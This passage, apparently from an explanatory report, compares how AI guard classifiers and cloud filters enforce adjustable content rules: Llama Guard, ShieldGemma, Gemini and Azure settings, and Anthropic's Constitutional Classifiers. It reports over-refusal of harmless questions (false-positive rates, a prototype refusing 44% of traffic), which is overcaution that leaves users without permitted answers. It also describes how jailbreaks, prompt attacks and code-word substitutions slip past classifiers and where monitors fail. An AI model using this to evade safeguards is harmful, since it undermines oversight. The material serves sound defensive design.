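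Developers can change what a category covers by editing the prompt only if the prompt contains the full category descriptions. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives two versions of the list, one with descriptions that developers can customize and one with names only. With names only, the classifier's weights determine what each category covers, and the developer has no description to edit. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that leading guard systems still rely mainly on categories fixed during training.

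Editing the categories in the prompt can have little effect. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user celmore25 described replacing the usual list with two categories, politics and competitors of the bank JP Morgan. The classifier still labelled a customer's question about savings rates at Goldman Sachs "safe". Meta's account replied that the score was 0.020. A longer description that named Goldman Sachs as a competitor raised it to 0.148, and a note added to the conversation to explain the violation raised it to 0.202. Both are far below 0.5, the threshold Meta used in its own tests of Llama Guard 2.

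This example covers only one message and an unusual rule. According to Meta's reply, the classifier may generalize poorly to categories unlike those in ordinary content moderation, and *DynaGuard* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the first version. A rule about biological weapons is closer to the training data, so rewording it may work better. But distinguishing textbook virology from dangerous virology takes expertise, and few of the original training examples concerned weapons of any kind.

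Meta first suggested that the user fine-tune the classifier on the new categories. It also suggested better descriptions and a different threshold. With the longer description, lowering the threshold to 0.14 would have caught the Goldman Sachs question. But the classifier gives one score for the whole list, so the lower threshold would have applied to the politics category too. Some other classifiers avoid this problem by giving each category its own score and threshold.

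### Whether coupling moves into the classifier

Editing one category in the prompt can affect the others, even though the classifier's weights don't change. The whole list is part of the input for every message, so a new sentence about vaccines could slightly change the score of a message about self-harm. A developer can prevent this by sending a separate prompt for each category. The self-harm prompt then doesn't include the sentence about vaccines, so the message's self-harm score stays the same as long as the software and settings do. With Llama Guard 4's 14 categories, each check then takes 14 runs of the classifier instead of one.

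Separate prompts do not help when the developer has to retrain, because all the categories share one set of weights. Neither Inan and colleagues nor Meta, in its documentation for later versions, reports how scores for the other categories change after a developer edits or fine-tunes one category. It is therefore unknown how much, if at all, changing one Llama Guard category affects the others.

Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails, a dataset that counts milder content as unsafe. Meta reports that on BeaverTails' own test prompts, the retrained classifier followed the new policy better (F1 rose from 0.736 to 0.852) but also flagged more harmless content (the false-positive rate rose from 5.9% to 10.1%). Meta gives only overall figures for this experiment and no new results for the 11 original categories.

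*Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guard models and found that later versions in the same series covered more kinds of risk but did worse on common ones. Teaching a classifier new categories may have disturbed the old ones, but a new version usually also has a different base model, new training data and revised definitions, and any of these could explain the decline. Piao and colleagues found that image classifiers' performance collapsed under unfamiliar policies. This is also consistent with changes to one category affecting others, though they changed whole policies and not single categories.

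A researcher could test this directly by fine-tuning the public weights on biology alone and comparing how often the classifier flags prompts from the other 13 categories before and after. This would not be expensive, because Llama Guard 4 runs on a single graphics processor.

Even if the test found strong coupling, the problem would be easier to contain than in a main model. The developer could put the old classifier back without touching the main model, or keep it for 13 categories and use a retrained copy only for S9. Using both classifiers would prevent the biology training from affecting the labels for self-harm, but both would have to run on every check. Requests that belong to two categories would still be a problem, since the old classifier might block a question that the new one allows.

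### False positives from version to version

Meta has reported false-positive rates since Llama Guard 2. It evaluated each new version on a new internal test and also ran the previous version on that test.

| Version | Base model | Categories | False positives in its own launch test | False positives in the next version's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (December 2023) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 6 | not reported | 2.7% |
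| Llama Guard 2 (2024) | Llama 3, 8 billion | 11 | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (July 2024) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14 | 4.0% | about 14% |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | cut down from Llama 4 Scout, 12 billion | 14 | 11% | no later version |

The last three rows give results for English. In both releases after Llama Guard 2, the newer version had fewer false positives when Meta compared versions on the same test, although the launch tests in the table make Llama Guard appear to get worse. Llama Guard 3's rate went from 4% on one test to about 14% on the next although the classifier had not changed. These rates therefore depend heavily on the examples Meta chose and are a poor guide to how many harmless answers a particular service would lose.

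In *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta also reports that the classifier caught 69% of unsafe English answers. For seven other languages it caught only 43%, with false positives at 3%. Suppose that a service produces 10,000 English answers, of which 100 are unsafe, and that the English rates carry over:

unsafe answers caught = 100 × 0.69 = 69

harmless answers flagged = 9,900 × 0.11 = 1,089

About 94% of the flagged answers would be harmless. Real traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases than Meta's test, which would lower that share. But when violations are rare, even a modest false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

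These rates are for checking answers. If the classifier checks the user's messages instead, it can stop a request before the main model processes it. In some of Meta's internal tests, this prevented more violations than checking answers did, but it also raised refusals more. Checking only the answer gives the main model a chance to respond safely to a question that looks dangerous, which the student with the vaccine question needs.

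Putting the rules in the prompt also creates a security risk. The classifier receives the policy and the user's text together, and Meta warns that attackers may be able to write messages that change or bypass its intended behavior. Editing the list also can't fix gaps in what the classifier knows. Meta recommends more complex systems where defamation, intellectual property or elections matter a great deal, because judging those categories can require current facts. Ramnauth and colleagues write that external classifiers are modular and easy to update, but that fixed categories and a finite amount of labelled data limit their coverage.

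Llama Guard 4 was still the newest version in the second half of 2026. Meta had by then moved on to its Muse models. *Muse Glimmer* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the one released on August 10 as Meta's first model with open weights since Llama 4, 16 months earlier. Meta's developer site covered the new models but still listed Llama Guard 4 in its Llama documentation and showed no successor. The site also documented *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a pair of much smaller classifiers that detect attempts to manipulate a model. They label text "benign" or "malicious" and take no category list, so a developer could not use them to change the biology rule.

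## ShieldGemma and cloud filter settings: one score and one threshold per category

Google's ShieldGemma receives the guideline for one category with each request and returns a score for that category alone, whereas Llama Guard returns a single score for its whole list of categories. To check for hate speech, hacking and dangerous biology, a developer runs ShieldGemma three times and can set a separate threshold for each. In *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) say they built it partly because some earlier classifiers returned a verdict without a probability or did not separate types of harm.

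### From a yes-or-no question to a score

A ShieldGemma prompt contains the user's message, one guideline and the question of whether the message violates that guideline. ShieldGemma's answer must start with "Yes" or "No". The guideline for hate speech, for example, forbids content that expresses or promotes hate based on race, religion and similar characteristics. A second version of the prompt is used to check the main model's answer and includes the user's message as context.

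The developer doesn't need the written reply. As in Llama Guard, the score comes from the probabilities of the possible first words, but here it compares the two permitted ones:

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of a word's probability, and T and α are settings that make the score more or less extreme. Zeng and colleagues used T = 1 and α = 0 in their tests, which reduces the formula to

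score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 6% and "No" 90%, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.06 / 0.96, or about 0.06. Raising T to 2 would change the score to 0.21, and raising α to 0.1 instead would change it to 0.14. Raising either setting moves scores closer to 0.5 but never past it.

Google made ShieldGemma by fine-tuning the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of its open model Gemma 2. The 10,500 training examples were mostly synthetic, and three people labelled each one. The guidelines cover sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity. Zeng and colleagues report results by category only for the first four. Their test set had just 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity.

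The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which Inan and colleagues used for Llama Guard. Each message's overall score is its highest category score.

| Classifier | Google's own test prompts | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | 0.883 | 0.886 | 0.811 |
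| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.840 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Llama Guard, first version | not tested | 0.847 | 0.626 |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, because Google's test prompts came from the same process as its training data. For OpenAI's set, the researchers replaced their own guidelines with OpenAI's eight category definitions, and the classifier did well even though it had not seen that wording in training. As with Llama Guard, a good overall score doesn't prove that it followed each new definition. The classifier's size made little difference. These results date from 2024, so the models compared are now old.

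In *Safer and Multimodal*, Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (2025) announced ShieldGemma 2, a version for images that uses the same formula. According to *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the model has 4 billion parameters and guidelines for sexual, dangerous and violent images. Developers can write their own guidelines, but Google fine-tuned the model only on those three. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page still listed it as the newest version, and Google had not replaced the 2024 text classifier.

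### What a threshold can change

Suppose a developer runs ShieldGemma with separate guidelines for biology, hacking and self-harm, and blocks a message if any score reaches 0.5. The scores below are invented.

| Message | Biology | Hacking | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do some vaccine makers grow live virus? | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A dryly worded request for help making a pathogen spread more easily | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
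| A request for help breaking into a laboratory's network to steal virus samples | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| A request for help breaking into a bank's network | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The developer raises the biology threshold to 0.7, and the student's question about vaccines gets through. The hacking and self-harm scores stay the same, because the threshold is applied after the classifier has scored the request. The system still blocks both network requests. By the measure of coupling introduced earlier, the change has zero effect on requests that violate only the hacking or self-harm rule, and the developer can know this without running a test. The change requires no retraining, and the developer can reverse it at once.

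The second message also gets through. The classifier ranks the student's question as more dangerous than the request about the pathogen, so any threshold that allows the question also allows the request. To allow the question and block the request, the developer has to change how the classifier ranks them, either by rewriting the guideline or by retraining the classifier.

Rewriting works as it does in Llama Guard, except that the new text appears only in the biology prompt and so cannot affect the other scores. Google's definition of sexually explicit content already has the kind of exception the developer needs, for sex education and medical terms. Google's tests of LlavaGuard, another image classifier that takes a written policy, suggest that changing the text can have a large effect. Of the images that were harmless under Google's rule on dangerous content, LlavaGuard wrongly flagged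 73% with its own policy and prompt and 31% with Google's, which is still far too many.

The developer also has to choose the threshold again after rewriting the guideline, because a score of 0.7 under the old text may correspond to 0.4 under the new one. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* warns that the classifier is highly sensitive to how the user words a guideline. Scoring a set of labelled biology questions before and after each edit would show whether the edit had improved the ranking or only raised or lowered the scores.

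If rewriting fails, the developer can fine-tune ShieldGemma on biology examples, since Google publishes the weights. As with Llama Guard, fine-tuning could shift scores for the other categories unless the developer uses the retrained copy only for biology.

Separate thresholds also help less when categories overlap. Zeng and colleagues gave their prompts to GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and found that it marked 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment too. A developer who used GPT-4 this way and raised only the hate speech threshold would still block most of that content under the harassment rule. ShieldGemma separated the categories much better, though it had the advantage of training on similar data. Human raters put 141 of the test examples in more than one category, so some of the overlap is in the content itself.

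### The price of separate checks

Each check adds false positives of its own. If check i flags a share fᵢ of harmless messages and the checks err independently, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

For ten checks that each flag 0.1% of harmless traffic, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996, or about 1%. A service with a million harmless requests a day would block about 10,000 of them, compared with 1,000 for a single check. Running all ten checks on both the question and the answer raises the total to about 2% of exchanges. If each of the ten checks flagged 2%, together they would flag about 18%.

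Overlapping errors lower the total error rate, as they do with a model and a single classifier. If all ten checks wrongly flagged the same messages, the total would stay at 0.1%. It can never exceed the sum of the separate rates.

On UnsafeBench, a set of images that other researchers had collected and labelled, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 11.3% of harmless images as dangerous and 4.1% as violent. If both rates applied to the same images and the errors were independent, the two checks together would wrongly flag 14.9% of them. The error rates would probably be lower on ordinary images, because the original researchers had labelled most of the test images unsafe before Google's team relabelled them under narrower definitions.

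A developer who adds a category and wants to keep the total number of blocked harmless questions constant has to raise some thresholds, and the classifier then misses more violations in those categories. Loosening the biology rule lowers that total, because every harmless question that only the biology check blocked now gets an answer.

ShieldGemma also adds computation because it needs a separate pass for each guideline. Checking six categories in both the question and the answer takes 12 passes. Running them in parallel limits the delay but not the total computation. *ShieldGemma 2* recommends storing the processed image and reusing it, because only the guideline changes from one request to the next. The text version also puts the message before the guideline, so the same method should work there. Zeng and colleagues suggest small models for live filtering, and judging by the 2-billion-parameter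 version's scores, developers have little reason to use a larger one.

### Filters that cloud customers set by category

Companies that rent out models offer a simpler version of the same control, in which they run the classifiers and the customer picks a level for each category from a menu. The table compares Google's Gemini API, the programming interface for its Gemini models, with Microsoft's Azure, a cloud service that offers models from several developers.

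| | Gemini API | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable harm categories | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous content | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm |
| What the level measures | How probable it is that the content is harmful | How severe the harm is |
| Settings | Off, or block from low, medium or high probability upward | Off, or block from low, medium or high severity upward |
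| Default | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | Medium for text models, low for image models |
| What the customer cannot switch off | Built-in protections against the most serious harms | Any of the four categories, unless Microsoft approves |

Google's *Safety settings* also lists an adjustable filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass the safeguards. Azure also has controls for jailbreaks and for personal information.

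A sample program in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. All four filters are at their strictest setting. The harassment filter gives the answer a probability of 0.72, which counts as medium, and blocks it. The other three filters give it probabilities below 0.0001. A customer who changed only the harassment setting to "block only high" would get the list of insults and keep the other three filters at their strictest setting.

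The ordinary Gemini API filters by probability alone. By default, Google Cloud's interface also considers severity and blocks an answer if either rating reaches the chosen level. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second sentence more severe. With a filter based on probability, a customer can compensate only roughly, by choosing a stricter setting in the categories where missing an unsafe answer would do the most harm.

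On Azure, the customer chooses a level, but Microsoft defines what each level contains. Its definition of medium violence includes historical references to genocide and the Holocaust that don't endorse them. It also includes instructions for violent acts that could cause mass harm. Suppose a company builds a history tutor on Azure. At the default setting, medium, the filter should block both if it follows the definition. If the company changes the setting to high, the filter should allow both. No setting permits a lesson on the Holocaust and blocks the instructions. (Microsoft lists history and education among the safe contexts for violence, so its own definitions point both ways, and the tutor's developer would have to test what the filter actually does.)

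The self-harm definitions create a similar problem one level lower. Low severity includes messages in which people describe their own experiences and seek professional help. Microsoft's example is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. A mental health service that chose the strictest setting would block such messages from the people it serves.

Microsoft's documentation also wrongly describes "Low" as the least restrictive setting and "High" as the most restrictive. In fact, "Low" flags everything from low severity upward, while "High" flags only high-severity content. A customer who relied on the documentation and chose "High" for safety would get the loosest filter short of turning it off.

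Neither menu has an entry for biology. On the Gemini API, a developer could loosen "dangerous content", but this would also loosen the rule for other dangerous activities, and the built-in protections would stay in place. *Understand and configure safety settings*, a page in Google's Firebase documentation, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these protections cover, and says customers cannot modify them. A change in such a built-in filter could explain the jump in interface-level refusals that Marshall and colleagues recorded for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Azure puts weapons in its violence category, so a question about a pathogen would probably fall there, if any category covers it.

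Azure customers can choose among the three levels, but they need approval to turn filtering off. In December 2025, Microsoft accepted applications for full control only from "managed customers" and was not admitting new ones. Customers can select a different set of filters for a single request, and the system can report a message's severity without blocking it. Microsoft estimates that each check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, so checking both the question and the answer adds about 100 to 200.

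A cloud customer still depends on the provider for changes to the classifier itself. Google Cloud ties each version of its adjustable filters to a version of the main model and does not update the filters for models it has already released. This keeps the effect of a customer's threshold from changing suddenly, but it also gives up much of the advantage of a separate classifier, because a customer with too many false positives has to wait for a new main model to get a better filter.

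### Whether turning a filter off loosens the rule

In July 2024, the Gemini API by default blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe in every adjustable category. For Gemini 2.5 and later, these filters are off by default, which Google attributes to "the model's inherent safety". For customers who keep this default, most of the category rules are therefore in the main model's weights, apart from the built-in protections.

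A customer whose adjustable filters are off by default can use the filter settings only to make the rules stricter. If Gemini refuses a harmless biology question at the default setting, the refusal comes from the model or from a protection that the customer can't change.

Neither Google's nor Microsoft's filter documentation plainly warns that the model may still refuse requests when the filters are off. Google comes closest, since its phrase about inherent safety implies that the model has its own limits, and Google Cloud notes that the filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior". A reader could infer that turning off a filter doesn't change the model's training. Microsoft explains that "Off" disables detection for a category but doesn't discuss refusals by the model, even in its advice for customers whose legitimate content gets blocked. A customer who had gone through the approval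 process might reasonably expect more answers than the model will give.

Google Cloud's response codes help a customer tell whether a refusal came from the filter or the model. When an adjustable filter stops an answer, the interface returns no text and the code "SAFETY". A refusal that the model writes itself should end like any other answer, with the code "STOP". Counting the two separately on a set of harmless questions would show how many refusals a looser filter could prevent.

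### How far the scores can be trusted

A developer who sets a threshold of 0.8 may assume that about 80% of the messages with that score are violations. This is true if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match the actual share of violations. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the calibration of nine classifiers on 12 datasets, including three versions of Llama Guard but not ShieldGemma.

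The researchers sorted each classifier's verdicts into groups by confidence, the probability it gave to the verdict it chose. In each group, they compared the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were right, and then averaged the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (group size / total) × |share correct − average confidence|

If a classifier is 95% confident in a group of verdicts and right about 75% of them, the gap between its confidence and accuracy for that group is 20 percentage points. Across the datasets, WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for checking users' messages, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for checking answers, at 11.4%. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1% for messages and 24.0% for answers.

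Most of the errors came from overconfidence. On one dataset, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. If few messages score between 0.5 and 0.9, moving the threshold within that range changes very few verdicts, and the developer has to set it using small differences between scores, such as 0.97 and 0.99.

Poor calibration alone isn't a serious problem for developers who pick thresholds by testing them on real traffic. They need harmful messages to score higher than harmless ones, but they don't need a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of harm. Liu and colleagues improved calibration somewhat by adjusting T, which is also in ShieldGemma's formula. This reduced the first Llama Guard's average calibration error on answers from 22.7% to 19.4%. But changing T doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help a threshold separate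 two messages that the classifier has ranked wrongly.

Instability is a bigger problem, because a threshold that works on one kind of traffic can fail on another. The first Llama Guard had a calibration error of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on the prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Small changes in the text also shift the scores. The same classifier put the probability of "safe" at 75.5% for a message that contained only a space, but at 18.2% for the single word "unsafe", which asks for nothing. WildGuard's probability fell only from 99.5% to 92.0%.

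Zeng and colleagues report that ShieldGemma's label can change when someone replaces one identity group in a message with another, even though they added training examples with such replacements to prevent this. A single threshold for hate speech may therefore be stricter for some groups than for others.

Language can have a similar effect. Microsoft trained and tested its four text filters in eight languages and warns that accuracy and false positives may vary in others. French is one of the eight, but in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's forum, a developer reported that Azure had blocked a French instruction to ask users whether they preferred the formal or the informal word for "you". The filter had labelled it "Sexual (medium)". A single complaint doesn't show how often such errors happen. The developer could have let the instruction through by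 choosing "high" for sexual content, but this would also have let through everything else that the filter rates as medium.

An output check's verdict can also depend heavily on the question. Liu and colleagues gave the Llama Guard models 100 safe and 100 unsafe questions, each with a blank answer, and asked them to judge only the answer. Llama Guard 3 rated the blank answers 62.9% likely to be safe on average after safe questions, but only 16.4% after unsafe ones. An output check that behaves this way will tend to repeat the input check's mistakes. The two checks together therefore produce fewer false positives than the formula for independent errors predicts, but the output check is less useful to a student whose harmless question looks dangerous.

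The scores also depend on which model wrote the answer. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the first Llama Guard's calibration error ranged from 10.5% for answers from Llama 2 to 49.4% for answers from Solar, another open model. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the researchers divided one dataset among ten models. Still, a developer who replaces the main model should retest every category's threshold, even if the classifier and its guidelines have not changed.

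## Constitutional Classifiers: rules turned into training data

If neither a new threshold nor a reworded guideline makes a classifier rank the student's vaccine question below a dangerous request, the developer has to retrain the classifier. That takes labelled examples, which are slow to collect by hand. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in January 2025, describes a way to generate them from a written policy called a constitution. The constitution lists, in ordinary language, what a classifier should block and what it should let through. Llama Guard needs its category list with every request, but a Constitutional Classifier doesn't, because it has already learned the rules from training examples.

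Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer most questions in a forbidden subject. The same procedure can also loosen a rule, which is what the developer with the biology task needs.

### From a constitution to a classifier

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published covers chemical weapons. It has one list of restricted content and three lists of allowed content.

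| List | Examples | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted chemistry | Acquiring, producing or weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals; evading export controls | Harmful |
| Harmless chemistry | School laboratory procedures, the chemistry of cooking, common medicines | Harmless |
| Harmful requests outside chemistry | Hacking into a computer system, making a fake ID | Harmless |
| Harmless requests outside chemistry | Writing a movie review, making a sandwich | Harmless |

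The classifier should let a hacking request through, because hacking is outside its subject. The main model's refusals or another classifier must handle it. Retraining this classifier for chemistry can't weaken the hacking rule, since this classifier doesn't enforce it. Retraining could make it block hacking requests by mistake, but the allowed examples help prevent that.

Anthropic has also used constitutions that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Retraining a classifier based on one of these constitutions for biology could shift its decisions on chemistry, the same risk as with Llama Guard.

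To turn the text into training data, the researchers use a helpful-only model, which has learned to assist users but not to refuse harmful requests. It writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filters out accidental refusals. To get more examples, the researchers translate and paraphrase these and add common disguises, which should not change the correct label. They also add ordinary harmless conversations from outside contractors. The amount of data can be modest. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained bioweapons classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful.

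The researchers then fine-tune two language models. The input classifier gets the conversation inside a template that ends with "The dialog was", and its score comes from the probabilities of the possible continuations, much as in Llama Guard. The output classifier gives a new score after every token of the main model's answer, so that the system can stop an answer partway. Its training uses the label of the complete answer, y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If pₜ is its score after t tokens, training minimizes

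loss = Σₜ −[y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)] + λ × (error in predicting the next token)

The sum penalizes the classifier at every position for wrongly predicting whether the whole answer will be harmful. The last term continues training it on ordinary text prediction, which limits overfitting, and λ sets that term's weight. In a test on 10,000 answers to disguised requests, the system stopped 117 only after they had given harmful information.

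Anthropic built both chemical-weapons classifiers from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been pretrained but not trained in how to treat users. Classifiers built from the safety-trained version performed worse. Sharma and colleagues suspect that safety training leaves biases in the model. For example, the model may have learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution restricts only those connected with chemical weapons. If they are right, broad refusal training makes it harder to teach a narrow rule, even to a separate classifier.

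### Why allowed categories must be written down

The chemical-weapons constitution includes both restricted and allowed entries with shared vocabulary, to teach the classifier where each restricted subject ends. It restricts information on how to get into chemical laboratories but allows "accessing a college laboratory", and it restricts scaling up the production of dangerous chemicals but allows scaling up agriculture. If every training example about laboratories or large-scale production were harmful, the classifier could learn to flag the words themselves.

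Sharma and colleagues tested the allowed lists by training classifiers without the examples generated from them, but with the general pool of harmless conversations. Including the allowed categories raised robustness, the classifiers' success at blocking attacks, by over 40%.

Harmless examples help a classifier block harmful requests because better separation between the two allows a lower blocking threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that false positives stay within a limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks. A developer could also use better separation to answer more harmless questions while blocking as many attacks as before.

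Leaving out any one of the three allowed lists made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. No single list mattered most for both the input and output classifiers. Even examples unrelated to weapons, such as making sandwiches, seem to have helped.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives with a feedback loop in which they found topics that the classifier blocked too often, added them to the allowed list and retrained the classifier. This is close to what the biology task requires, though Sharma and colleagues give no figures for it.

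*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight classifier, also uses a constitution that specifies, for each subject, both the behavior to block and the legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. The constitution guides the generation of harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent. Sharma and colleagues are more cautious about such close cases. They left automatically generated attacks out of their chemical-weapons training data because the supposedly benign examples were so similar to restricted content that they added noise. Close examples probably help only when their labels are reliable, and in virology it can take an expert to label them.

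### What a rule change requires

Suppose that a biology classifier built this way blocks the student's question about live virus in vaccine production. To change the rule, the developer has to:

1. add the explanation of vaccine production to the allowed list, and define more precisely what remains restricted;
2. generate new requests and answers for the changed categories;
3. retrain the input and output classifiers;
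4. choose their thresholds again;
5. test the result on attacks, on ordinary traffic and on every other category that the same classifiers cover.

For the chemical-weapons system, Sharma and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while staying within several limits on false positives. Under one limit, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on a public set of longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points.

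The main model's weights stay the same. Unlike an edit to a Llama Guard prompt, which applies to the next request, an edit to a constitution has no effect until the new classifier has passed its tests. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of a biology constitution for Claude Fable 5 took several weeks. The constitution can be long and detailed, though, because the classifier doesn't have to process it with every request, and the training data can illustrate each rule with thousands of cases.

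Anthropic's researchers also considered putting the safeguard in the main model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write that this risks side effects on the model's performance, makes later patches harder and complicates an already complex training process. Sharma and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, the improvement from fine-tuning models on successful attacks didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from text to code.

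Claude 3.5 Sonnet by itself refused 3.6% of 1,000 conversations about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. Loosening the constitution could reduce the classifiers' blocks but not the model's own refusals.

A rule enforced by a separate classifier applies only where that classifier is running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

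### What the first version cost

Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, its chat service, because the researchers had put robustness first. They then greatly expanded the allowed list, reset the thresholds, varied the training data more and switched to a smaller classifier model.

With these changes, the chemical-weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. Most of the added cost came from processing the input a second time, since the average request had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The 0.38-point increase is for chemical weapons alone; under the prototype's wider constitution for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

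The errors also affect some users much more than an average over all traffic would show. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry conversations, about nine times the general increase. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was that a small model couldn't follow advanced chemistry.

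The effect on speed depends on whether the classifier checks the model's input or its output. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a small input classifier can run in parallel with the main model without delaying the first word of the answer. A standalone output classifier is always at least one step behind the text it checks.

### Exchange classifiers and the two-stage cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive designs that followed the separate input and output classifiers. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic rolled out its current system earlier in 2026. The table gives compute relative to the older design, not the main model. All four systems use constitutions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

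| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as its first stage | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. An output classifier that checks only the answer can miss harmful content when the user has arranged for harmless words to stand for dangerous ones. The exchange classifier scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring as the main model writes. Anthropic could use its existing input classifier for this without special training. The design used 50% more compute because a larger model had to process the answers.

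It also refused about half as much traffic as the older design. Context can show whether an answer is harmful or harmless. For example, a paragraph on growing a virus looks less alarming after a question about vaccines. Context can also mislead, as it did when Llama Guard 3 rated blank answers based on the questions before them.

The cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap classifier on everything and a more accurate one only on what the cheap one flags. If f is the share of traffic that reaches the second stage,

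total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

In the first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second-stage classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The full system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, a larger saving, because Anthropic also updated the second-stage model and made the software more efficient.

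Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it escalates an exchange instead of refusing it. In the final design, it escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges went through. However, the second stage can't catch a harmful exchange that the first stage passes. If a developer sets the first stage to escalate less often, the system costs less to run but may miss more harmful exchanges.

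Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final design would add roughly 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% is about 0.8%. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but that comparison is much less secure because the two figures measure different things. The original 0.38 figure was an increase in refusals across a sample of conversations, with classifiers for chemical weapons guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 0.05% is the share of queries flagged in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, under a wider constitution. In the paper's own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one, so most of the gain from the final step was in reduced compute.

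Nobody in the paper's bug-bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the first prototype, but Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bug-bounty program had found one against the first generation. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. These findings are too few to show how much safer the final design is than the two earlier ones.

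### A first stage that depends on the main model

The first stage of the final design is a probe on the main model's activations. The main model computes these numbers for every token anyway, and the probe combines them into a score:

score at token t = σ(W · activations at t + b)

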